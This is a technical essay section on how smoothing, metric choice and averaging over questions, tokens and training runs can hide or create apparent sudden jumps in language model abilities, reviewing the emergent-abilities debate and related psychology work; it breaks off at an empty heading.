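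Other studies smooth before looking for a critical point. *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep neural networks* (2023) uses a Savitzky–Golay filter to estimate the second derivative of a curve that shows how a measure of the network's loss surface changes with the learning rate. Without smoothing, small fluctuations make that derivative extremely noisy. Before filtering, the study averages the curve over random starting parameters, which is a useful safeguard. But Schmid and colleagues consider the filter impractical for higher derivatives, and in their tests it left about twice as much noise as the replacements did, even in the first derivative. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* prints its raw curves beside the smoothed ones it uses to estimate critical times, so readers can check them.

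*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides training into stages at the points where a smoothed measure of the model's complexity stops changing. It states that the boundaries depend on the gaps between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether training is measured in steps or their logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must be to mark a boundary. Reporting these choices matters because smoothed noise on a flat curve also has many points with zero slope, and a narrower smoothing window produces more of them.

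A simpler way to date emergence is to use a fixed score threshold. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", which holds that models learn skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the tasks that combine them. They used 91 simple and combined tasks and about 20 checkpoints per model. A task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds a set level, such as 50% or 80%. A score that climbs steadily from 0 to 100 also gets an emergence date under this rule, so the date doesn't show whether the skill appeared suddenly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they care about the order in which tasks become feasible, not how sharply they emerge.

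Noise can make the first crossing come too early, because a single lucky score is enough. Some of the tasks have only 20 questions, which gives a standard error of 11 points at 50% accuracy. If the true score rises by 5 points per checkpoint, noise of that size moves the first crossing about one checkpoint earlier on average. As a check, Liu and colleagues also required accuracy to stay above 80% for three consecutive checkpoints. The order of emergence still agreed well between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 (1 means an identical order), compared with 0.86 for the 50% threshold without that requirement.

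Agreement fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 when emergence was defined as reaching 50% or 80% of a model's own best score. This relative rule assigns an emergence date to any model that gets at least one answer right. For example, a model whose best score is 6% reaches half of it at 3%, although it has barely learned the task. Under the fixed threshold, the task correctly counts as not having emerged.

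## Did smoothing shape the debate over emergent abilities?

Smoothing along the horizontal axis played almost no part in the debate over emergent abilities. The main papers plotted raw scores for separate models or checkpoints, and none of their conclusions depends on LOESS or the Savitzky–Golay filter. Researchers argued about the choice of metric, success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, and whether partial progress counts as an ability. They do smooth other data, mainly training loss, but in the two best-documented cases the window was too narrow to hide what they were looking for.

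### What the main papers plotted

Wei and colleagues started the debate in 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured success rates as low as one in 100,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual predictions through training.

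| Paper | Horizontal axis | Data | Smoothing along the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Training compute or model size | One score per model | None |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Model size | Four GPT-3 models, plus published scores | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Model size | Models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters | None, but a fitted formula |
| Du and colleagues | Training loss | Checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart | None |
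| Baherwani and colleagues | Training step | Checkpoints up to 1,000 steps apart | None |

Smoothing comes up once, as a suspicion about another group's data. Du and colleagues wanted to check their results on Meta's LLaMA models but had no access to the checkpoints, so they read the scores and losses off Meta's published charts. Most points from the four models lay on one trend, but the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models at the same loss during the first 10% of its training. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have applied exponential smoothing to one of the charts.

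That would work only if Meta smoothed the scores more heavily than the loss. An exponential average lags, so smoothing the scores makes an improving model look worse than it is. The smoothed loss also lags, so the plotted loss is too high and the model's scores look better than they should at that loss. Du and colleagues' main result doesn't depend on how Meta smoothed its curves, because it comes from models they trained themselves.

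### How a gradual change produces a sharp score

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the loss on a single token. For illustration, they assume that it falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises gradually with size. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p^L. The table shows this for ten-token answers.

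| Chance of each token being right (p) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right (p¹⁰) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 19.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose an answer has 10 tokens, a model gets each one right independently with probability p, and the answer is correct only if every token is. Accuracy is then p^10. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 removes an average of one wrong token per answer and adds half a percentage point to accuracy. Raising p from 0.85 to 0.95 removes just as many wrong tokens but adds 40 points. This is a steep rise rather than a jump, because p^10 changes continuously whenever p does, but it can look like a jump if the models tested are widely spaced.

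For example, suppose α is −0.4 and a model with 350 million parameters gets half its tokens right. In March 2023, OpenAI offered GPT-3 models with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. At those sizes, the formula gives ten-token accuracies of 0.1%, 1.7%, 12% and 56%. The average number of wrong tokens out of ten falls much more evenly, from 5.0 to 3.4, 1.9 and 0.6.

On a logarithmic size axis, longer answers shift this curve to the right without making it steeper, because raising p to the power L has the same effect as dividing N by a constant. With α at −0.4, raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes a roughly 2,200-fold increase in model size, whatever the answer length. The curve looks sharper for longer answers because more of the tested models fall on the flat part at the bottom.

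The formula can also fit the best-known example, three-digit addition in GPT-3. The scores of 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion imply an α of about −0.93. The same curve gives about 0.6% at 6 billion, in line with the reported scores below 1%. This is weak support, because a formula with two free constants can always fit two scores, so only the third tests it. The loss on addition would also have to fall much faster with size than the loss on general text does, and the argument includes no explanation for this.

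The formula also holds only if errors on different tokens are independent. If a model got either all ten tokens right or none, the whole answer would be right with probability p, and requiring every token to be right would not make the curve sharper. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is not strictly true, but in their tests accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

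### The experiments with GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues showed the four GPT-3 models two worked examples, then asked them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. They scored the same answers by accuracy and by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size, while edit distance improved steadily.

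"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also kept accuracy as the metric and generated more questions. Every model then scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. A small test can easily miss a low success rate. If a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each token right and every answer is ten tokens long, a 200-question test has an 82% chance of recording no correct answers. It takes about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

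Four models provide only weak evidence that the improvement is steady. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and a jump in p between those sizes would look like part of a steady improvement. The original claims of sharpness relied on similarly sparse data. The experiment therefore removes evidence for a jump without showing that none occurred.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sharp curves on purpose. They trained image networks whose error fell gradually with size, then counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, or only the sets of images classified without a mistake. These new scores rose sharply with size. This shows that a metric can create the pattern by itself, but not that it did so in any particular language model. They write that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages.

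### Measuring breakthroughs from raw differences

Many models with reported emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published scores from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They used a measure that BIG-bench calls "breakthroughness" and they call the emergence score. With the models in order of size and yᵢ as the score of model i, it is

± (highest score − lowest score) / √median((yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

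The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. A sudden gain between neighbouring models increases the numerator but barely changes the median in the denominator, so it produces a large value.

Both parts of the fraction use raw scores, and smoothing them first would ruin the measure. Suppose a series has the invented scores 25, 26, 24, 55 and 56. The differences between neighbouring scores are 1, −2, 31 and 1, which gives an emergence score of 20. A steady climb from 24 to 56 in four equal steps gives 4. A three-point moving average cuts the first series' emergence score to 3.1, so the series with the jump ranks below the steady climb.

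BIG-bench's companion measure, linearity, uses the mean of the squared differences instead of the median, so one big gain lowers the score. The raw series with the jump scores 2.1, compared with 4 for the steady climb. Zhao and colleagues used both measures to find the seeds with the most sudden and the most gradual curves.

Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. Their score could only indicate possible emergence, so they also examined a list of cases that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, had compiled by hand. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade together accounted for more than 92% of those cases. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. These counts are consistent with the argument, but a metric that most tasks use would appear in most emergent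 cases anyway.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Schaeffer and colleagues required an emergence score above 100, a cut-off it calls notably stringent. For a 30-point jump to reach 100, the median difference between neighbouring models must be below 0.3 points. That can happen on an exact-match test where all the small models score zero. On a multiple-choice test with 3 points of noise, the median difference is about 2.9 points, so the same jump scores only about 10. The measure therefore favours metrics on which weak models all get the same score, and the count of five metrics is probably too low.

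Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some combinations of task, metric and model family in BIG-bench could look emergent through noise alone. They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their figures (at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and 10 model families) multiply to 88,000, which is still enough to produce false alarms.

### Why changing the metric is not smoothing

Changing the metric rescores each model separately, so it can't spread a jump along the horizontal axis. The next table shows this for a long series of evenly spaced models in which p itself jumps from 0.6 to 0.9. LOESS fits straight lines with a half-width of three models.

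| Position relative to jump | 2 before | 1 before | 1 after | 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each token being right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten-token accuracy | 0.6% | 0.6% | 34.9% | 34.9% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| LOESS of the accuracy | 4.0% | 12.8% | 22.7% | 31.4% |

The jump stays between the same two models whether the analyst counts correct answers or wrong tokens, but LOESS spreads it over four models. This difference strengthens Schaeffer and colleagues' case, because if a real jump in p lay behind the sharp accuracy curve, edit distance should have shown it too, provided the models were close enough together.

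But someone who needs correct sums doesn't benefit from nearly correct ones, and gets three times as many correct sums when p rises from 0.85 to 0.95. Hu and colleagues therefore reject the change of metric, which doesn't explain the sudden rise in exact matches. The gradual metric may be more useful for forecasting, though, because it shows progress while accuracy is still near zero.

### A threshold under continuous metrics

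Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens. The scores of all three models followed roughly the same curve on each of 12 tests when plotted against training loss. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four, including MMLU (a broad set of exam questions) and GSM8K, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

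This threshold remained on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns to the options. Schaeffer and colleagues had used this score to show that sudden gains in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under a continuous metric.

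Du and colleagues object that the Brier score, where lower is better, can improve without any learning about the questions. On a four-option test with the right answers spread evenly, a model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5, and a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model separates right answers from wrong ones, so only scores below 0.75 show real progress. Du and colleagues suspect that the LaMDA chart shows Brier scores divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks shown, and the sudden gain did not disappear.

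The "tipping point" in Du and colleagues' curves is a change in slope rather than a jump, because the scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. Their result is therefore compatible with gradual improvement, but it weakens the case that the improvement can be predicted. A developer who tracked only the probability of the right answer on MMLU would have seen a flat line until the loss reached that threshold. Nor can 2.2 serve as a warning sign for every model, since loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

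Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format, which may explain part of the threshold. If so, models may have had some of the knowledge earlier, but the test couldn't detect it.

Evidence from 2026 makes it harder to attribute every sudden gain to the metric. Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on predicting a single token, such as the next digit in a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very small and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Requiring several correct tokens can't explain this jump, because the task required only one.

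To find what caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues looked at attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use. They copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it. This recovered most of the gain, so the new patterns were probably the main thing the earlier checkpoint lacked.

The models are small, and the main tests use one prompt at a time. Most checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, so a steep rise could fit between two of them. Using probability as the metric can also make a change look sharper. If the log-odds of the right answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else) rise steadily from −6 to 6, the probability goes from 0.2% to 99.8%, with about three quarters of the gain in the middle third. Even so, these are raw values of a continuous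 metric in real language models, and they differ from what Schaeffer and colleagues' argument would lead us to expect.

### Tasks that need every step

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the mathematics of p^L but doesn't think it makes emergence a mirage. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), he compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, particularly long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin the result.

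Barak's second point is that even if researchers could predict a model's loss exactly, they may not know which tasks it would solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute could not. Schaeffer and colleagues could explain addition because they knew how to divide the answer into digits. For a complex task that no model has yet solved, researchers may not know which simpler abilities it requires.

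Barak also cites experiments on parity, the task of telling whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Both the error and the loss fell abruptly, and only the network's internal weights showed gradual progress. A continuous metric therefore does not guarantee early warning, because the quantity that changes gradually may be one that nobody knows to measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues partly agree, writing that the best metric depends on human preferences. The remaining disagreement is about what to call an ability. Barak's explanation of why whole tasks have thresholds still holds, and Baherwani and colleagues found a similar dependence inside a network. Their repetition task needed both an attention head that looked at the previous token and another that copied.

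Hu and colleagues tried to make performance on hard tasks predictable without changing the metric. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct, then estimates the success rate as r divided by the number of samples. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 samples. When r is 2 and the true rate is low, the estimate averages about twice the true rate, so the method is better for comparing models than for measuring exact rates.

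If success follows the formula exp(−cN^−α), written here with a positive α, then

log(−log(success rate)) = log c − α log N

which is a straight line in log N. Hu and colleagues fitted such lines to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best-known prediction, for the programming test HumanEval, was 5.987% against a measured 5.990%. The other three predictions made with the same question-by-question approach were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the measured value. These are good results for success rates that an ordinary test might record as zero, but the headline figure is the best of four.

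On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, progress sped up as models grew instead of following a straight line. Hu and colleagues call this "accelerated emergence". The other three tasks lacked usable estimates for the smallest models, which failed even with 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues also prove that multi-step reasoning can't cause accelerated emergence if each step follows the formula, because the easy steps improve first and the hardest step then holds the whole task back, slowing progress relative to the line.

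This theorem doesn't contradict Barak, because progress on a multi-step task can still look sharp on an ordinary accuracy chart. Even a straight line on Hu and colleagues' scale looks sharp there. But the theorem does mean that the number of steps can't explain why progress accelerated on some tasks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow, but they describe their test of this idea as superficial.

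PassUntil also can't test Du and colleagues' threshold on MMLU, because it requires tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds. Its forecasts depend on a smooth formula continuing to hold at larger sizes, although it doesn't use neighbouring scores to adjust its measurements.

By 2026, neither side's strongest claim had prevailed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes many reported jumps partly to metrics or mixtures of tasks, and others to real transitions. It lists forecasting a threshold from small models as an open problem. The 2025 survey flatly rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under other metrics, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the dispute as one about metrics. Given Baherwani and colleagues' results, the mixed view in *From Approximation to Emergence* is the most convincing.

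### Where AI researchers do smooth

Studies of training loss use smoothing more often, because developers log the loss every few steps and it fluctuates a lot. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues examined why two well-known studies disagreed about the best model size for a given amount of compute. They smoothed the loss at each step by averaging over a window that extended 5% of the step number in both directions, so the window at step 10,000 runs from step 9,500 to step 10,500.

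These smoothing settings are very unlikely to have hidden the effects the researchers were looking for. The researchers compared models at compute budgets that doubled each time, so the smoothing window was narrow compared with the gaps between budgets. If the loss falls as the step number to the power −0.1, averaging over such a window raises it by about 0.005%. For a loss of 3, that is 0.00015, well below the sampling error of 0.001 to 0.002 in the validation loss, which was measured on text kept out of training.

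Porian and colleagues also took useful precautions. They plotted the raw loss behind the smoothed curve, checked the smoothed values against the validation loss, and used them in the analysis only where they had no validation loss. The smoothing window grows in proportion to the step number, so its width is constant on a logarithmic axis. Smoothing would still turn a sudden drop in loss into a ramp covering about 10% of the training completed by that point. This would matter for dating an abrupt change, which Porian and colleagues were not doing.

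Lakkapragada (2025), *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, is a harder test because it studies abrupt changes. It examines whether the time a network takes to change state depends on the change in its "free energy", which combines loss and complexity. In one experiment, Lakkapragada trained 60 very small networks for 4,500 steps each, smoothed the loss over about 10 steps, and counted a transition wherever a segment of the curve accounted for at least 10% of the total fall in loss.

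A 10-step window covers about 0.2% of the run, so it couldn't have hidden a lasting drop of that size. It could merge two drops a few steps apart, or change where a segment begins and ends. In a noisy curve, brief upturns may split one long drop into pieces too small to count, and smoothing may rejoin them.

The fitted line relating transition time to free energy sloped upwards with smoothing, contrary to the hypothesis, but downwards with a simpler method that used no smoothing. Lakkapragada reports both results and calls the experiment inconclusive. The two methods may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the reversal to smoothing alone, but it shows how much a conclusion about transitions can depend on the method used to find them.

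Smoothing is riskier in *Double Descent Optimization Pattern and Aliasing* (2021), which looks for double descent, where a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again during training. For error curves that are too noisy, it proposes applying a Savitzky–Golay filter and then fitting polynomials. A wide filter window could flatten a short rise in the error, and after a sudden drop the filter could produce a false dip followed by a return to the true level. Smoothing could therefore hide or imitate part of the double descent pattern, so the raw curve and the window width both matter.

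AI researchers also use LOWESS on other axes. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, a study of hint-following, uses a span of 0.2 and no outlier rounds. With 800 question-hint pairs per model, each local fit uses about 160 pairs. If the 800 pairs were spread evenly along the axis of unprompted answers, smoothing would turn a sudden change in a hint's effect into a ramp about 10 percentage points long. That is acceptable because the study summarises broad trends.

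*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses LOWESS to correct reward models, which score other models' answers during training and tend to favour long ones. The method estimates the reward expected at each length and subtracts it, on the assumption that true quality doesn't depend on length. If the bias jumped at a particular length, LOWESS would spread the jump over neighbouring lengths, so answers just below it would get too little reward and those just above it too much.

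## Do averages over questions, tokens and training runs hide jumps?

Averaging can turn many sudden jumps that happen at different times into one gradual rise, even without any smoothing along the horizontal axis. Researchers have found this in language models when averaging over tokens, test questions and training runs. Averaging can also create a sudden jump. If a model improves on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones, the overall score can stay flat and then rise suddenly.

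### Ten runs that jump at different times

Suppose ten training runs differ only in their seed. Each scores 0 on a task until it suddenly learns the task, and 1 from then on. The first run learns it at checkpoint 1, the second at checkpoint 2, and so on.

| Checkpoint | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seventh run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
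| Mean of all ten | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0 |

The mean is a straight ramp because it equals the share of runs that have learned the task. If each jump has size d, the mean gains

d × (share of runs that jump)

between two neighbouring checkpoints. The ramp therefore shows when the runs jumped, but not how abruptly. Averaging does little harm if the jumps coincide. If six of the ten runs jumped at checkpoint 5, the mean would rise by at least 0.6 there.

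A ten-point moving average of a single run would produce the same ramp. Testing checkpoints more often would shorten that ramp, because ten points would span fewer training steps, but it would not shorten the ramp in an average over runs.

The spread across runs can help reveal the jumps. These ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 halfway up the mean curve, whereas ten runs that improved steadily together would have a standard deviation of zero throughout. But on a chart, a shaded band around the mean looks like uncertainty about a single curve, so readers could easily miss that no run ever scored 0.5.

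### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. According to the review *Slow or sudden*, Krechevsky argued in the 1930s that researchers must study each animal as an individual, and William Estes took up the issue in the 1950s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, a paper on how people and animals learn categories, summarises Estes's warning that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. In 2004, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam analysed individual animals in several standard learning experiments. They concluded that the gradual group curve was an artefact of averaging and that most individuals improved abruptly.

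Average curves can hide sudden jumps in human learning. *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning* compares two tasks with nearly identical average curves. On one task, individuals performed at chance for many trials and then suddenly solved it, apparently by discovering a rule. On the other, they improved gradually as they memorised the items.

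A gradual average doesn't show whether individuals learn gradually or suddenly. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, followed a suggestion by Gallistel and colleagues and fitted a flexible S-shaped curve to each rat's responses. The rats often started responding late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn repeated lists, notes that average performance improves gradually with each repetition, but that this doesn't establish that any one person improves gradually.

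Smoothing can add to the effect. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* describes a conventional analysis that moved a window across the breaks between training sessions and then averaged over 20 subjects. This produced a smooth S-curve that hid the changes in performance caused by the breaks.

One remedy is the backward learning curve, which shifts each individual's curve so that the moment of success falls at zero before averaging. Applied to the ten runs above, it restores the jump exactly. But aligning the curves can also create a jump from noise. For example, runs might improve steadily by 1 point per checkpoint, with 3 points of independent noise. If an analyst aligned each run at the largest of its 20 gains, the average would show a gain of about 9 points at zero, although scores would return to the trend on either side.

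Individual curves are also noisier than averages. *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005) therefore treats the choice between individual and averaged data as a trade-off between two risks.

### A smooth loss made of stepwise tokens

The loss of a language model is an average over a very large number of tokens. Wang and colleagues studied how it breaks down in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. They recorded the loss on each token of a fixed validation text and fitted it with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

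loss = ℓ + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here, a is the position along the axis, ℓ is the loss after the token is learned, and Δ is the size of the fall. The centre of the fall, τ, is the token's learning time, and λ sets how steep the fall is. Most of the change happens near τ, with a plateau on either side.

The slope of such a curve is a bell-shaped pulse centred on τ. When Wang and colleagues lined up the pulses by learning time, they had much the same shape. The rate at which the total loss falls at position a is then approximately

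∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

where g is the average pulse and p describes how the learning times are spread. Mathematicians call this a convolution. It puts a copy of the pulse at every learning time and adds up the copies.

This sum closely matched the measured slope of the total loss against training steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, against the amount of training data across 50 runs, and against model size across 60 runs. In four further tests on a 19-million-parameter model, the match had an R² of 0.955 to 0.988.

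Kernel smoothing uses the same mathematics. A smoother with fixed weights, such as a moving average, replaces a jump with a ramp whose slope follows those weights. In the total loss, the spread of learning times acts as the weights and blurs the individual pulses. Unlike a smoothing window, which an analyst chooses, this spread is a property of the model and the data.

The calculation also explains why it is hard to infer from the total how abruptly each token is learned. If learning times have a standard deviation of 10,000 steps and each pulse has one of 1,000 steps, the combined standard deviation is √(10,000² + 1,000²) = 10,050 steps, because variances add in a convolution. Making every token learn twice as abruptly would reduce it only to 10,012. The close match is therefore weak evidence that tokens are learned suddenly, since narrow pulses of many different widths would match equally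 well. The curves for individual tokens are much better evidence.

An experiment with artificial data supports the idea that the shape of the total loss curve depends on when each part is learned. Wang and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, with equal numbers of each length. The model learned short expressions first and long ones last, and its total loss fell almost in a straight line, much like the mean of the ten runs above. On natural text, where many tokens are learned early and fewer and fewer later, the total loss follows a power law.

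The main weakness is that a sigmoid has only one transition, so fitting one produces a single transition however many the token had. If a token's loss fell in two equal, sudden drops, a fifth and four-fifths of the way through training, the best-fitting sigmoid would be close to a straight line. It would account for 77% of the variation, and the two jumps would count as one slow change. If the analyst also calculates the pulses from fitted sigmoids, they will look alike partly because they share a formula. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract each token's dominant learning event, and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

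### Jumps hidden inside a single example

Even the loss on one token can combine several skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method to separate them. It splits the loss first by example and then by direction in the model's parameter space.

1. At intervals during training, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many parameters.
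2. Between each pair of checkpoints, multiply the slope of an example's loss in each direction by the distance the model moved that way, and add a correction for curvature. This estimates how much that movement changed the loss.
3. Add up these changes over training to get a separate curve for every example and direction.
4. In each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

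Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped answer tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the groups mostly reflected the digit's position, and at most 51% of the tokens in any group required a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the purest group did. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

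They also counted groups with a "hidden" breakthrough, meaning one after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off. 36% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with none for the ordinary loss curves. This contrast probably overstates the difference, because they dated each breakthrough using Chen and colleagues' greatest-acceleration formula, which picks only one moment per curve. Ordinary loss curves change fastest early in training, so the formula would miss a smaller, later breakthrough.

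Selection also affects POLCA's results, because the method discards directions in which the average loss does not fall and, within each remaining direction, examples whose loss rises. In the arithmetic experiment, this removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens per direction. A sudden fall in loss in one direction may also coincide with a rise in another, leaving the model's answers unchanged. A breakthrough in one direction is therefore not necessarily a jump in ability, though POLCA is still good evidence that smooth curves can conceal separate skills. The method also needs very frequent checkpoints, every 20 steps in the arithmetic experiment, which may be impractical for large models.

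### Runs that either learn a task or don't

Zhao and colleagues found that runs with different seeds often fall into two groups by score, those that have learned a task and those that haven't. In the invented example below, successful runs score 90 and the others score 10, and the share of successful runs grows gradually with model size.

| Share of runs that succeed | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
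|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 18 | 34 | 46 | 54 | 66 | 82 |
| Most common score | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The mean rises gradually, but the most common score jumps by 80 points between the third and fourth sizes. A developer who trains one model at each of those sizes has a 30% chance of seeing an 80-point gain and a 20% chance of seeing an 80-point loss. Either change would be a real difference between the two models, but it would not mark a fixed size at which the ability becomes possible.

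In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models of each size 200 times to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The most common accuracy among the runs jumped at a certain model size. The mean rose more smoothly, and so did the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy, except between two and three layers. The runs split into two groups suddenly, at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another, although most runs still failed at those sizes. What the models could learn therefore changed abruptly, but at a smaller size than the jump that a single run per size would usually show.

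The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so they did not come from marking answers as right or wrong.

To study larger models, they took Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then retrained 80 copies on each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. Because these copies were retrained from a finished model rather than trained from scratch, the results don't show how often full-scale training runs would split into two such groups.

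An average over training runs can still show a sudden jump. In a test of English grammar, the mean accuracy of 80 small models jumped from near 0% to about 80% once 10% of the training sentences favoured the correct rule. Even so, the individual models were split between near-zero and high scores.

For an evaluator, averaging over runs is riskier than averaging over questions. If one model learns 200 questions at different times, its total score rises gradually, and the developer can see the rise. But the mean of many runs may not describe any model. A mean of 18 in the table indicates a 10% chance that the next run will have the full ability, not that the run will have a small part of it.

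### Sudden gains at random times

Baherwani and colleagues observed similar randomness during the training of ordinary language models. They studied ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters. For each model, they looked for the first checkpoint at which it gave the correct next token the highest probability.

The time at which models learned to repeat a sequence varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models never learned to do it. All ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned the task earlier on average. Averaging over the ten seeds would have spread the jumps in the correct token's probability across the whole range of learning times.

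Those results come from a single example per task. When Baherwani and colleagues tested several examples of the repetition task, each still showed a jump, but at different times. The score on a test made of many such examples would therefore rise more gradually than the probability on any one of them.

The examples seem to rely on some of the same attention heads. For each example, Baherwani and colleagues identified the 16 heads with the most influence on the leap in the largest model. Across seven seeds, an average of 23% of the heads identified for any example were identified for all of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In one seed, the overlap was only 7%. The researchers speculate that a model may learn how to copy all at once, but learn at different times when to apply it. The overlap fits this idea but doesn't test it directly.

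A jump in one part is also harder to see in an average of many parts. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer model on an artificial task with 16 output bits, each determined by three input bits. The total loss had visible plateaus and drops, and the drops occurred when the model learned individual output bits. With 16 equal parts, each drop is about 6% of the total. On a 200-question test, one question changes the score by only half a point, well below the usual noise.

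Wang and colleagues, by contrast, compared the same tokens across three independent runs and found that the losses fell at similar times. If that holds generally, averaging over runs would blur token losses much less than averaging over tokens does. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues showed representative tokens from ordinary text, while Baherwani and colleagues chose a few skills that depend on particular attention patterns. Neither result justifies assuming that a new ability will appear at the same time in every run.

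### Opposite trends that create a threshold

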